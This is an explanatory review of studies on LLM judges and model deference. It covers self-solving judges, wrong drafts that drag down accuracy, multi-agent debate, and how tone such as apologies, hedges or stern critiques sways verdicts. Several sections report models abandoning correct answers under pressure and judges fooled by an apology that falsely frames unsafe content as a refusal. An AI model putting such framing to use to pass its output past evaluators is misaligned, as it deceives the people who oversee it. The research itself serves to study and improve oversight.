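### Judges that solve the problem themselves

Many of the judges worked out their own answer and compared it with the candidate's, rather than simply following the candidate's steps. This can protect a judge from a persuasive mistake, but a judge whose own answer is wrong will reject a correct one.

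In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls then in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice added. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, a far stronger model, assumed that Bob had to return the exact ball Alice had moved, answered 1/5 and marked the correct answer wrong.

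To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for mistakes in the solutions that GPT-4o wrote while judging. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake. This share and the false rejection rate both rose with difficulty. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges rejected.

On some hard questions with three options, this habit made judges worse than chance. Suppose a judge always picks a wrong option and passes only answers that match it. It rejects every correct answer and, because there are two wrong options, passes about half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is about 25%.

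Such a judge trusts its own answer too much rather than deferring to the candidate. But judges don't always compare a candidate's answer with their own, as the primes example shows. Even when Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem first, it missed more mistakes by stronger candidates than by weaker ones.

### Reasoning judges and newer models

The main experiment used models without long reasoning. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues repeated it with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, in which the models write out much longer reasoning before the verdict. Both were still less likely to reject wrong answers from stronger candidates. Unlike the judges without long reasoning, they also caught more mistakes as the problems got easier. Zhou and colleagues also tested the much larger Qwen3-235B, without long reasoning and only on mathematics, and it followed the same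 pattern as the original 15 models.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts marked every step of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and the three models graded one another's steps. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three models caught its mistakes most easily.

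A model's strength did not fully explain how hard its mistakes were to catch. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's mistakes were the hardest to catch. Pandit and colleagues matched the problems less strictly than Zhou and colleagues did. The two papers also share two authors, so this is not a fully independent replication.

The material was too hard for the weaker models that Pandit and colleagues tested as judges, which accepted almost every step, correct or not. Longer reasoning helped some of the better judges. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 61 to 75, on a measure that combines the share of correct steps accepted with the share of wrong steps rejected. Longer reasoning may not help judges check facts, which they can't work out from the question. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), raising the reasoning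 effort of GPT 5.4 models from low to medium widened the gap between how well they confirmed true statements and how well they rejected false ones.

More recent models still miss many mistakes in proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had models write university-level proofs and then judge 888 proofs that experts had marked. The table shows five of the judges, with d' and c calculated from the published rates:

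| Judge | Undergraduate problems proved | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 64.5% | 27% | 21% | 1.42 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 62% | 4% | 1.49 | −1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 29% | 22% | 1.32 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 51% | 6% | 1.53 | −0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 61% | 5% | 1.38 | −0.98 |

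Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many of the undergraduate problems as gpt-oss-120b but passed about the same share of invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 passed far fewer invalid proofs, mostly because it was stricter. Its d' was barely higher than the much weaker gpt-oss-120b's. These rates apply to difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which an earlier model's repeated verdicts had disagreed.

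On 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests, models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so proof-writing ability was only weakly related to overall judging performance (0.21).

Kong and colleagues also compared the mistakes GPT-5.5 made with those it missed. Of its 94 failed proofs, 28 failed because of faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. As a judge, it passed 112 invalid proofs, and 99 of them had flaws of these two kinds. The high share partly reflects which flaws were in the proofs it graded, but it still missed many mistakes of kinds it seldom makes itself. The experiment can't show whether the writing misled GPT-5.5, because the model never graded the same flaw presented in two different ways.

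## How a weaker model's wrong attempt changes a stronger model's own answer

Many of the judges that Zhou and colleagues studied solved the problem themselves. But a judge usually reads the candidate's solution first, so its own answer may not be independent, as when GPT-4 copied a candidate's arithmetic error. Experiments in which models solve problems instead of grading solutions can measure this influence by comparing the answers a model reaches alone with those it reaches after reading someone else's mistake.

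### Solving with a wrong draft in view

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, had 11 models solve problems alone, then again with one or two wrong draft solutions in the prompt. They told the models to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake and label the draft "Correct" or "Incorrect". A model could adopt a draft it judged correct. Otherwise, it had to write a full solution, which could reuse sound ideas from the draft. A model could therefore get a problem wrong by accepting the draft, or by rejecting it and then making a mistake of its own.

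For each set of problems, Cheng and colleagues took drafts from the three open-weight models that solved the most problems alone. The drafts were these models' wrong solutions, without the long reasoning that came before them. Cheng and colleagues wanted realistic drafts, because very poor ones might lower accuracy for uninteresting reasons. They kept only problems on which these three models had produced at least two correct and two wrong solutions.

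That left few competition problems. AIME and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for school students, and each set started with 30 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers alone and then with one wrong draft, over 16 attempts at each problem:

| Model | AIME 2024 (10 problems) | AIME 2025 (13) | HMMT 2024 (16) | HMMT 2025 (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 → 88.1 | 87.5 → 81.7 | 76.6 → 77.7 | 91.1 → 84.8 |
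| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 → 98.8 | 94.2 → 90.4 | 90.6 → 87.5 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 → 67.5 | 78.4 → 61.5 | 61.7 → 52.0 | 80.4 → 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 → 43.8 | 66.8 → 55.3 | 48.8 → 39.8 | 61.0 → 48.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 → 17.5 | 51.9 → 18.8 | 40.2 → 13.3 | 58.6 → 20.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved more of these problems alone than any of the models that wrote the drafts, so they give the clearest test of a weaker model's influence on a stronger one. When shown a wrong draft, GPT-5 lost about six points on two of the problem sets and almost nothing on the other two. Gemini 3 Pro's scores barely changed. Adding a second wrong draft did not clearly lower either model's scores further.

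With a draft, GPT-5 gave 12 more wrong answers in 208 attempts on AIME 2025 and 21 more in 336 on HMMT 2025. Cheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the GPT-5 and Gemini models. By the usual formula for proportions, the standard errors of these differences are about 3.5 and 2.5 points, so the AIME drop could be chance and the HMMT drop probably isn't, at least on the 21 problems tested. Across all four problem sets, GPT-5 got 86.0% right alone and 82.8% with a draft. The Gemini figures need some extra caution because the published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2025 are identical in every condition, which may be a copying mistake.

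The open-weight models' scores do have 95% intervals. GPT-OSS-20B scored 51.9% ± 1.5 on AIME 2024 without a draft and 17.5% ± 1.6 with one. These intervals look too narrow, since 160 independent attempts would normally give about ± 8 and ± 6, but the 34-point fall is well outside even those wider intervals.

That fall does not show a strong model following a weaker one, because all three models that wrote the AIME 2024 drafts solved more of the full exam than GPT-OSS-20B did. Nemotron-32B is a better comparison because it was the best open-weight solver on all four competitions. The drafts it read therefore came either from itself or from weaker models, and its accuracy still fell by 10 to 17 points.

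### The draft and the instruction to check it

On both AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025, the instruction to check a wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy more than the draft itself did. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction but left the draft in view, the model's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 41.3% on AIME 2024 and from 20.5% to 42.3% on HMMT 2025.

The instruction to check the draft affected other models differently. It made almost no difference to Nemotron-32B on AIME 2024, but it helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nemotron-32B got 49.4% of GPQA questions right with the instruction and 39.4% without it, compared with 66.8% when it answered without a draft.

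GPT-OSS-20B's answer depended heavily on whether the draft was right. With the same instruction and a correct draft, the model got 73.1% right on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% on its own, so the instruction did not simply confuse it. The main experiment shows only the losses because it used only wrong drafts. In a further test with one to four drafts, correct drafts generally brought large gains, and accuracy fell further as the number of wrong drafts grew.

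The order of the prompt also affected accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. Putting the question first and the draft in the middle raised Nemotron-32B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 65.5% to 73.8%. On a set of questions about short computer programs, the same order lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 81.0% to 55.5%.

### Copied structure in the Game of 24

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model copied something from the draft or was distracted by it. Cheng and colleagues looked for copying in the Game of 24, where the player combines four whole numbers from 1 to 13, using each once, into an expression that equals 24.

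Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches meet. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into another, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation. For example, a draft for the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 might be (8 × 6) ÷ (4 + 2), which equals 8. The correct solution (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2) is one change away, because only the plus sign becomes a minus. Another correct solution, (4 + 8) + (6 × 2), is several changes away.

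Across the models they compared, Cheng and colleagues found that a model's solutions were closer to the draft when it had read the draft than when it had worked alone. They compared the two because any two attempts at the same puzzle use the same four numbers and so will look somewhat alike.

The models often rejected a draft and then wrote something that resembled it. The prompt allowed them to reuse sound ideas, so they may just have followed instructions, but the gap hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues removed that permission. A model that accepts a wrong draft will also copy it whole, which lowers the average distance. However, the gap generally remained when they kept only the attempts in which the model had declared the draft incorrect.

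A solution that resembles a wrong draft can still be correct, since changing one sign can be enough to repair the draft. After rejecting the draft, five of the six models came within four points of their solo accuracy on this game or exceeded it, while Qwen3-32B lost eight points. So the draft still affected how these models built their solutions, but most of them were about as accurate as when they worked alone.

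The measure requires solutions that form a tree, so it would not work on an ordinary proof or essay. For suitable tasks, one could apply it to the solution a judge writes while grading.

### Knowing that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues gave six open-weight models a new prompt that stated repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and told them not to copy it. If models went wrong only because they failed to notice the mistake, this warning would be enough to correct them.

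The warning label helped some models. Nemotron-32B got 76.9% right on AIME 2024 with a labelled draft, compared with 67.5% with an unlabelled one and 83.8% alone. GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% with or without the label, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with it (25.0%) than without it (43.8%). The labelled prompt still included an instruction to work through the draft looking for the error, which had already hurt the two GPT-OSS models, so the draft may not have caused all of their loss of accuracy.

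On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of the six models did better when shown a wrong draft labelled as wrong than when answering alone. The label rules out one option, which may explain the gain, but no model beat its solo score on GPQA, which is also multiple-choice.

GPT-OSS-20B did worse after reading a wrong draft even when it had recognised, without being told, that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues examined the attempts with unlabelled drafts in which the model had correctly written "Incorrect". On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B got only 28.5% of these attempts right, against 51.9% when working alone, while Nemotron-32B got 93.3% right, against 83.8% alone. This selection favours attempts in which the model understood the problem, so it probably exaggerates Nemotron-32B's gain and understates GPT-OSS-20B's loss.

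Cheng and colleagues suggest that models built on attention, the mechanism that lets each new word draw on all the earlier text, have no way to reset their reasoning after they reject something. They did not test this explanation, and the large differences between models show that training also matters.

### Two partial remedies

In the first remedy, the model cleans up the draft before using it. In one version, it revises the draft, then solves the problem with the revised draft in view. In the other, it writes a general plan before seeing the draft, keeps only the draft's correct steps that fit the plan, then solves the problem with those steps.

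Filtering the draft by a plan worked better than revising it. On GPQA, Nemotron-32B got 68.5% right with a filtered draft, slightly more than the 66.8% it got alone, but only 48.1% with a revised one. The plan may help because the model writes it before the draft can influence it, whereas a revision starts from the draft. Filtering does not always help, though. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B got 39.1% right with a filtered draft, about the same as with an untouched one, compared with 70.6% alone. Both versions also at least double the computation.

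As a second remedy, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In these examples, the model reuses the answer from a correct draft. When the draft is wrong, it finds the error and then starts again with a solution it had originally written without seeing any draft.

Training raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 when it was given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored alone before training. On the other three competitions, it gained only two to seven points. When it was given a correct draft, its accuracy fell by 22 to 28 points on all four competitions. On AIME 2024, it fell from 73.1% to 50.6%, roughly what the untrained model scored alone. The training seems to have taught the model to disregard drafts more than to tell correct ones from wrong ones.

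More simply, the judge can solve the problem in a separate session before it reads the candidate's work, as GPT-4 did in one condition of the test by Zheng and colleagues. The candidate's text then can't influence the judge's solution, although the judge still reads that text when it compares the candidate's solution with its own.

### Debate between models of unequal strength

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. Developers use these debates hoping that the models will correct one another's mistakes. When the models differ in strength, a debate also shows whether the stronger ones keep their correct answers.

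Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three models of clearly different ability. Alone, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Teams of three debated for two rounds and then took a majority vote. Wynn and colleagues compared this vote with a vote on the same team's first answers, so the difference comes from the discussion. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets and repeated each test five times. The percentages before and after debate for five of the teams were:

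| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Accuracy fell in both teams in which two stronger models debated one Mistral. If both stronger models start with the correct answer, the team can end up wrong only if at least one of them changes its answer. For the team with two GPT-4o-minis, the drops were no larger than the standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The team with two Llamas lost 7 to 8 points on each dataset, and on MMLU and GSM8K that is more than twice the standard error of the difference.

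The weaker partner accounts for only part of that loss. Three Llamas without a Mistral also lost 3 to 4 points by debating, and adding the Mistral roughly doubled the loss. But two Llamas with one GPT-4o-mini improved on MMLU and GSM8K.

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that models changed them from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model agreed with it. The debate prompt may have encouraged these changes by presenting the other models' reasoning as "additional advice". They then tried a prompt without that phrase, which promised a point for each correct answer and told the models to maximise their points. It did not reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

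Newer models did much better on a different task. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The models had to work out each player's role from the players' statements, and they debated one player at a time. On six-player puzzles, individual models fully solved 27.1% before the debate and 55.6% after it. This may be because a model can test a proposed role against the statements, which it can't do with a fact it doesn't know. The debate also gave the models more steps to reason, so the other models' arguments may not explain the whole gain.

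A wrong majority was hard to overturn. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model that began a round sharing the majority's wrong answer ended it with the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. Models that began in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. The low correction rates don't prove deference, because these models already had the wrong answer, and Flash-Lite may have been unable to find the right one. They do suggest that stronger models are less likely to keep a mistake just because others share it, although even the strongest failed to correct it in about two-thirds of cases.

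### From solving to grading

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues resembles grading because their prompt asked the model to judge the draft before solving the problem. But a judge that solves the problem incorrectly can still reach the right verdict. Suppose the correct answer is 19 and the candidate's answer is 20. A judge that also gets 20 will pass the wrong answer, while one that gets 21 will still reject it, but for a bad reason.

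The published accuracies do not show how many of the stronger model's wrong answers matched the wrong draft, but they do limit how many could have. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 got 18.3% of its AIME 2025 attempts wrong. If it had graded by passing only the drafts that agreed with its own final answer, it would have passed at most 18.3% of the wrong drafts.

The published results also contain some evidence about the verdicts themselves. Nemotron-32B wrote "Incorrect" at least once on all 60 competition problems and on 649 of the 653 Game of 24 puzzles. On 28 of the 132 GPQA questions, it never did so in any of its attempts, and the same was true of 276 of the 569 questions from MMLU-Redux. When it worked alone, however, it answered those 28 questions correctly about 68% of the time and those 276 about 57% of the time. (These two percentages follow from the published averages and do not appear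 in the paper.)

Nemotron-32B's lack of ability can't explain all of those missing rejections. A few may be verdicts in the wrong format, but that problem would have shown up on the mathematics problems and puzzles too. The drafts for GPQA came from Nemotron-32B itself and two weaker models, so this is fairly direct evidence that a capable model can fail to reject a wrong solution to a question it often gets right. Cheng and colleagues never showed it the draft's final answer without the working, so it is unclear whether the argument or the answer alone persuaded it. The pattern also fits the earlier experiments on reasoning chains, in which judges had more trouble with facts they had to remember than with steps they could check.

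Other parts of the experiment apply less directly to grading. The models were allowed to build on the draft, but judges rarely are. A judge that replies with one word writes no solution that the draft could distort. Judges in practice also grade a mix of correct and wrong answers, so the benefit of reading correct work may partly offset the harm.

Debate is further from ordinary grading, because a judge with one candidate faces no majority and isn't asked to revise its answer over several rounds. The results are more relevant to panels of judges that discuss their verdicts. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested such panels with small open-weight models. The judges decided whether answers by two other models were correct, and the prompt gave them the reference answer, so they didn't need to solve the problems. Three judges gave their verdicts, criticised one another's and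 revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

No panel did better than its strongest member alone. The best panel of different models agreed with the answer key on 84.5% of verdicts, 3.3 percentage points below its strongest member. Judging by the published accuracies, that member was Qwen3-4B, at 87.8%. Laddha and colleagues think a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a judge that was right can switch to another judge's confident wrong verdict.

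Persuasion may not explain all of the 3.3 points, because two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one that never changes its verdict. Laddha and colleagues do not report how the same three judges would have voted before the debate. They also ran debates among three copies of Qwen3-4B, which scored 87.0%, so debate without a weaker partner lowered the score by at most 0.8 points.

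## Apologies, confidence and other matters of tone

A wrong argument can persuade a judge through the reasons it gives. Tone adds no reasons, so testing its influence means rewording an answer without changing its claims.

One test in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) checked whether judges still preferred the same answer in each pair after GPT-4o rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions in an emotional tone. In the paper's illustration, the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 begins with "Regrettably" and continues with a lament about the cruelty of reality. Few models would write about decimals that way, but other researchers have since tested phrases that models use all the time.

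### An apology before an unsafe answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges to pick the safer answer in each of 2,303 pairs. The answers were written by models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest concerned sexually explicit content, toxic language, misinformation and self-harm. The judges could also declare a tie, and they gave no reasons for their choices.

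The researchers then put the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of an answer and left the rest unchanged. In their example, the apology comes before a set of tweets claiming that aircraft are spraying the sky with unknown substances. In other versions, they added a made-up source or a friendly offer of more help, or had a model reword the answer at greater length.

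They measured the effect in two ways. In one test, the judge compared an answer with its own altered copy. The two were equally safe, so a judge that ignored the alteration would always call a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage that the original won. The other test was closer to normal use. The judge compared answers by two different models, and the researchers measured how far one model's win rate moved when they altered all of its answers. The table shows the results for the apology:

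| Judge | Agreement with human raters | Preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | +39 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | +40 | +5 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 |
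| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | +76 | +12 |

GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. The scores in this column are so high partly because the two texts differed only in the apology. When the answers also differed in substance, the apology moved win rates by at most 15 points. That is still far more than chance would produce, since rerunning the same comparisons changed win rates by less than one point.

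These numbers do not show how much of the shift was deference. The judges agreed with the human raters on only 62 to 71% of pairs, so many of the judges' original verdicts may have been wrong.

The apology also presents the answer as a refusal. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose it because models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so an apology is normally a sign of a safe answer. A judge misled by the apology has accepted a false description of the answer, which is closer to adopting its framing than its tone. The friendly offer of more help is a purer test of tone, and it moved win rates by no more than two points. The claim to be refusing may therefore explain most of the apology's effect, although nobody tested an apology without that claim.

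The made-up source didn't impress the judges either. It left win rates unchanged or lowered them, by up to eight points.

### Larger judges and a panel

In four of the five model families, the apology moved win rates less when the larger model was the judge. The exception was the GPT-4 family, in which all three models were among the most affected. When judges compared an answer with a copy of itself, the judge's size made no consistent difference.

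A judge's agreement with humans did not predict how well it resisted the apology. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement, yet the apology barely affected its judgments. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with humans more often, but the apology affected its judgments the most. A developer who picks a judge only by how well it matches human ratings could end up with one whose judgments change when an answer includes an apology.

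Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels of judges that decide by majority vote. The best panel, made up of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, agreed with humans on 70% of pairs, about as often as the best single judge. It was much less sensitive to the alterations than individual judges typically were, but the apology still swayed it.

The table suggests why a majority vote could not cancel the preference for the apology. None of the three panel members leaned against the apology, and two leaned strongly towards it. The researchers chose these three partly because one favoured the first answer and another the second, so those preferences could cancel out. They also chose them by their results on the same data they then used to test the panel, so the panel might do less well on new answers.

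### Hesitant answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test that comes closer to changing tone alone. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, half by GPT-4 and half by New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. GPT-4o added either a hesitant phrase, such as "I'm not sure", or a confident one, such as "very confidently", chosen from those that models use most often. Human annotators checked that the results sounded natural. Five LLM judges, given a reference answer, then marked each answer correct or incorrect.

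In a separate test with 823 items, the judges had to pick the correct one of two outputs, this time without a reference answer.

The table shows how hesitant phrases changed the results. The first two columns cover GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 wrong. In the last column, only the correct output of each pair contained hesitant phrases.

| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance | Picked the correct output |
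|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5% → 52% | 53% → 13% | 77% → 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% → 23% | 15% → 10% | 77% → 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5% → 8% | 32% → 24% | 89% → 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14% → 12% | 8% → 12% | 93% → 86% |
| GPT-4o | 7% → 26% | 18% → 11% | 93% → 88% |

When judges compared pairs of answers, the added phrases least affected the judges that did best without them. GPT-4o lost 5 points and Llama 3 8B lost 30. But when GPT-4o graded single answers, a hesitant phrase made it reject about a quarter of the correct ones, and it was affected more than GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This is possibly because some phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", can look like a failure to answer when the judge has no second answer for comparison.

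GPT-4o deferred to the candidate's doubt even though it had the reference answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its mistakes. On 19.4% of the correct answers, it gave the right verdict without the phrase expressing doubt and the wrong one with it. The reverse happened on 0.4%.

Hesitation mainly made GPT-4o stricter. By the earlier formulas, its threshold, c, rose from −0.27 to 0.29 on GPT-4's answers and from −0.11 to 0.16 on New Bing's. Its sensitivity, d', fell from 2.4 to 1.8 on GPT-4's answers but stayed at about 2.2 on New Bing's, so the results don't clearly show that it got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

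Human graders were not swayed in the same way. Three annotators graded 100 answers that included hesitant phrases, another three graded the same answers with confident phrases instead, and three more graded them with neither. The groups' accuracy was 87.0%, 87.3% and 87.3% respectively, a difference of one verdict out of 300.

Hesitant phrasing can reverse a ranking of two models. When Llama 3 70B compared outputs by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hesitant phrases to GPT-4o's outputs only, it won 22.8% of the time. Some of the changes they tried to the judge's prompt helped, but none solved the problem.

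### When hesitation is real evidence

One could reply that a judge should pay attention to hedging, because a model may hedge more when it is wrong. Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and that it hedges on 7 of those and on 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Then only 7 of the 19 hedged answers (37%) are correct. A judge that can't check the answers would be right to doubt the hedged ones. This would not be deference, because the judge would otherwise be guessing.

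This reply doesn't justify the behavior of judges that had a reference answer, because any doubts the candidate expressed are irrelevant once a judge can see that the answer matches the reference.

The idea that the judges read tone as evidence also can't explain how they treated confidence. A confident phrase should then have made them more willing to accept an answer, but none of the five accepted more of GPT-4's correct answers when they sounded confident, and most accepted fewer. When the judges compared pairs of outputs, a confident phrase on the correct one lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 93.3% to 90.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 67.4%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* cites earlier findings that models tend to be overconfident when they use such phrases. That is a good reason to ignore a claim of certainty, but not to mark an answer down for it.

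The value of a hedge depends on the candidate model. A judge would need data on how often that model's hedged answers are correct, which a single answer can't provide. Penalising every hedge rewards models that present uncertain answers as certain.

### Confident reasons for wrong answers

The added phrases were short, and the answers contained little reasoning. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models answer questions incorrectly and write full explanations defending the answers as if they believed them, without hinting at the mistake. In a separate prompt, the same model then had to say whether both the answer and the reasoning were wrong.

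On average, the models recognised about 90% of these texts as wrong. (The paper adjusts its scores for guessing, and the percentages here reverse that adjustment.) The newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised all of its wrong texts and GPT-4o about 95%, compared with 80% for GPT-5 and 74% for Claude Opus 4.5. The samples were small, though, and the standard error for Claude Opus 4.5 is 10 points.

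For multiple-choice questions, Mancoridis and Hitzig counted only those that the model had first answered correctly, so fewer of the failures can be explained by the model being unable to answer the question. But some of the failures may not be the judge's mistakes, because a model asked to write a wrong answer may accidentally write a correct one, and the scoring did not check for this. The test also had no version in a neutral tone, so we can't tell from it whether confidence made the errors harder to notice. Each model graded its own text, so the test does not cover a strong judge reading a weaker model's text.

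In another version, the answer was correct but the reasoning was wrong. The models detected the faulty reasoning only 79% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did no better than chance. Models may be more likely to miss a bad argument when its answer is correct than when its tone is confident.

The "dilemma" of the title comes from combining 12 tests of this kind, which measure how consistently a model judges what it has just written. The more consistent models also repeated more of the errors in a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed. This correlation holds across ten models but disappears across medical concepts within a single model. Still, it is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a sign that it is right.

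### Two judges of the same answers

Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, compared an older judge, GPT-4o, with a newer one, GPT-5.2. In the RAudit procedure, one model criticises another's reasoning without seeing the correct answer, and the other model then revises its work. Five models went through this with 1,000 questions about cause and effect, each built around a trap such as a hidden common cause. The two judges separately assessed the same responses from before and after the critique.

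The table shows the share of correct answers that each model gave up after the critique, and the net number of answers that the critique improved:

| Candidate | Gave up correct answers (GPT-4o judging) | Gave up correct answers (GPT-5.2 judging) | Net improvement (GPT-4o judging) | Net improvement (GPT-5.2 judging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.4% | 12.7% | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1% | 33.3% | +30 | −11 |
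| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 50.8% | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.6% | 17.2% | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 34.8% | −10 | −42 |

The critique seemed to help four of the five models when GPT-4o was the judge, but with GPT-5.2 as judge it helped only Llama. Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge missed how readily models abandon correct answers under pressure.

That would support using stronger judges, but the comparison shows only that the two judges disagree. It does not include how often each judge agreed with the correct answers, so GPT-5.2 might have been applying a different standard rather than judging more accurately. GPT-5.2 was not simply harsher, because it counted fewer cases than GPT-4o in which Llama gave up a correct answer. The comparison also did not vary the tone of the responses, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was misled by revisions that merely sounded better.

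### A polite critic and a stern one

In another test, Chang and Geng varied the critic's tone by giving the same critique either a polite or an authoritative opening. The authoritative opening led the five models to give up 28.8% of their correct answers, compared with 19.3% for the polite one. It also led them to correct more of their wrong answers, 30.7% instead of 25.2%. In total, the models gave up 49 more correct answers with the authoritative opening and corrected only 34 more wrong ones.

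When the tone changed, GPT-3.5 abandoned its correct answers 14.8 percentage points more often but corrected no more of its wrong ones. GPT-4o hardly reacted. But apologies and hesitant phrases easily swayed GPT-4o when it was the judge, so a model's resistance to one kind of tone is little evidence that it will resist another.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's verdicts, which often differed from GPT-5.2's in the other comparison. They also describe a candidate reading criticism of its own work, whereas a judge reads an answer it didn't write.

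In mathematics, the result seemed to be the opposite. After an earlier prompt had suggested a wrong answer, the polite critic led models to abandon 88 correct answers and the stern one only 32. But this difference may have little to do with politeness, because the critics also differed in what they told the models. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly worked out that a house cost $9,500 more than the budget. The polite critic mentioned the suggested answer of $11,403 and asked whether a setup fee was missing, and Claude then invented one. In the published examples, the stern critic usually pointed out a contradiction in the model's reasoning instead.

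### Rewarding a tone and adopting it

The effects described above all concern the judge's verdict, but a judge could also adopt the candidate's tone in its written assessment. It might correctly fail a confident but wrong answer, yet describe the mistake so mildly that a reader thinks it is minor. Or it might correctly pass a hesitant answer, but repeat the candidate's doubts as if they were its own findings. Either assessment would mislead anyone who relied on it.

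The two effects can combine. If a judge writes its assessment before its verdict, it generates the verdict from text that includes any hesitation in the assessment.

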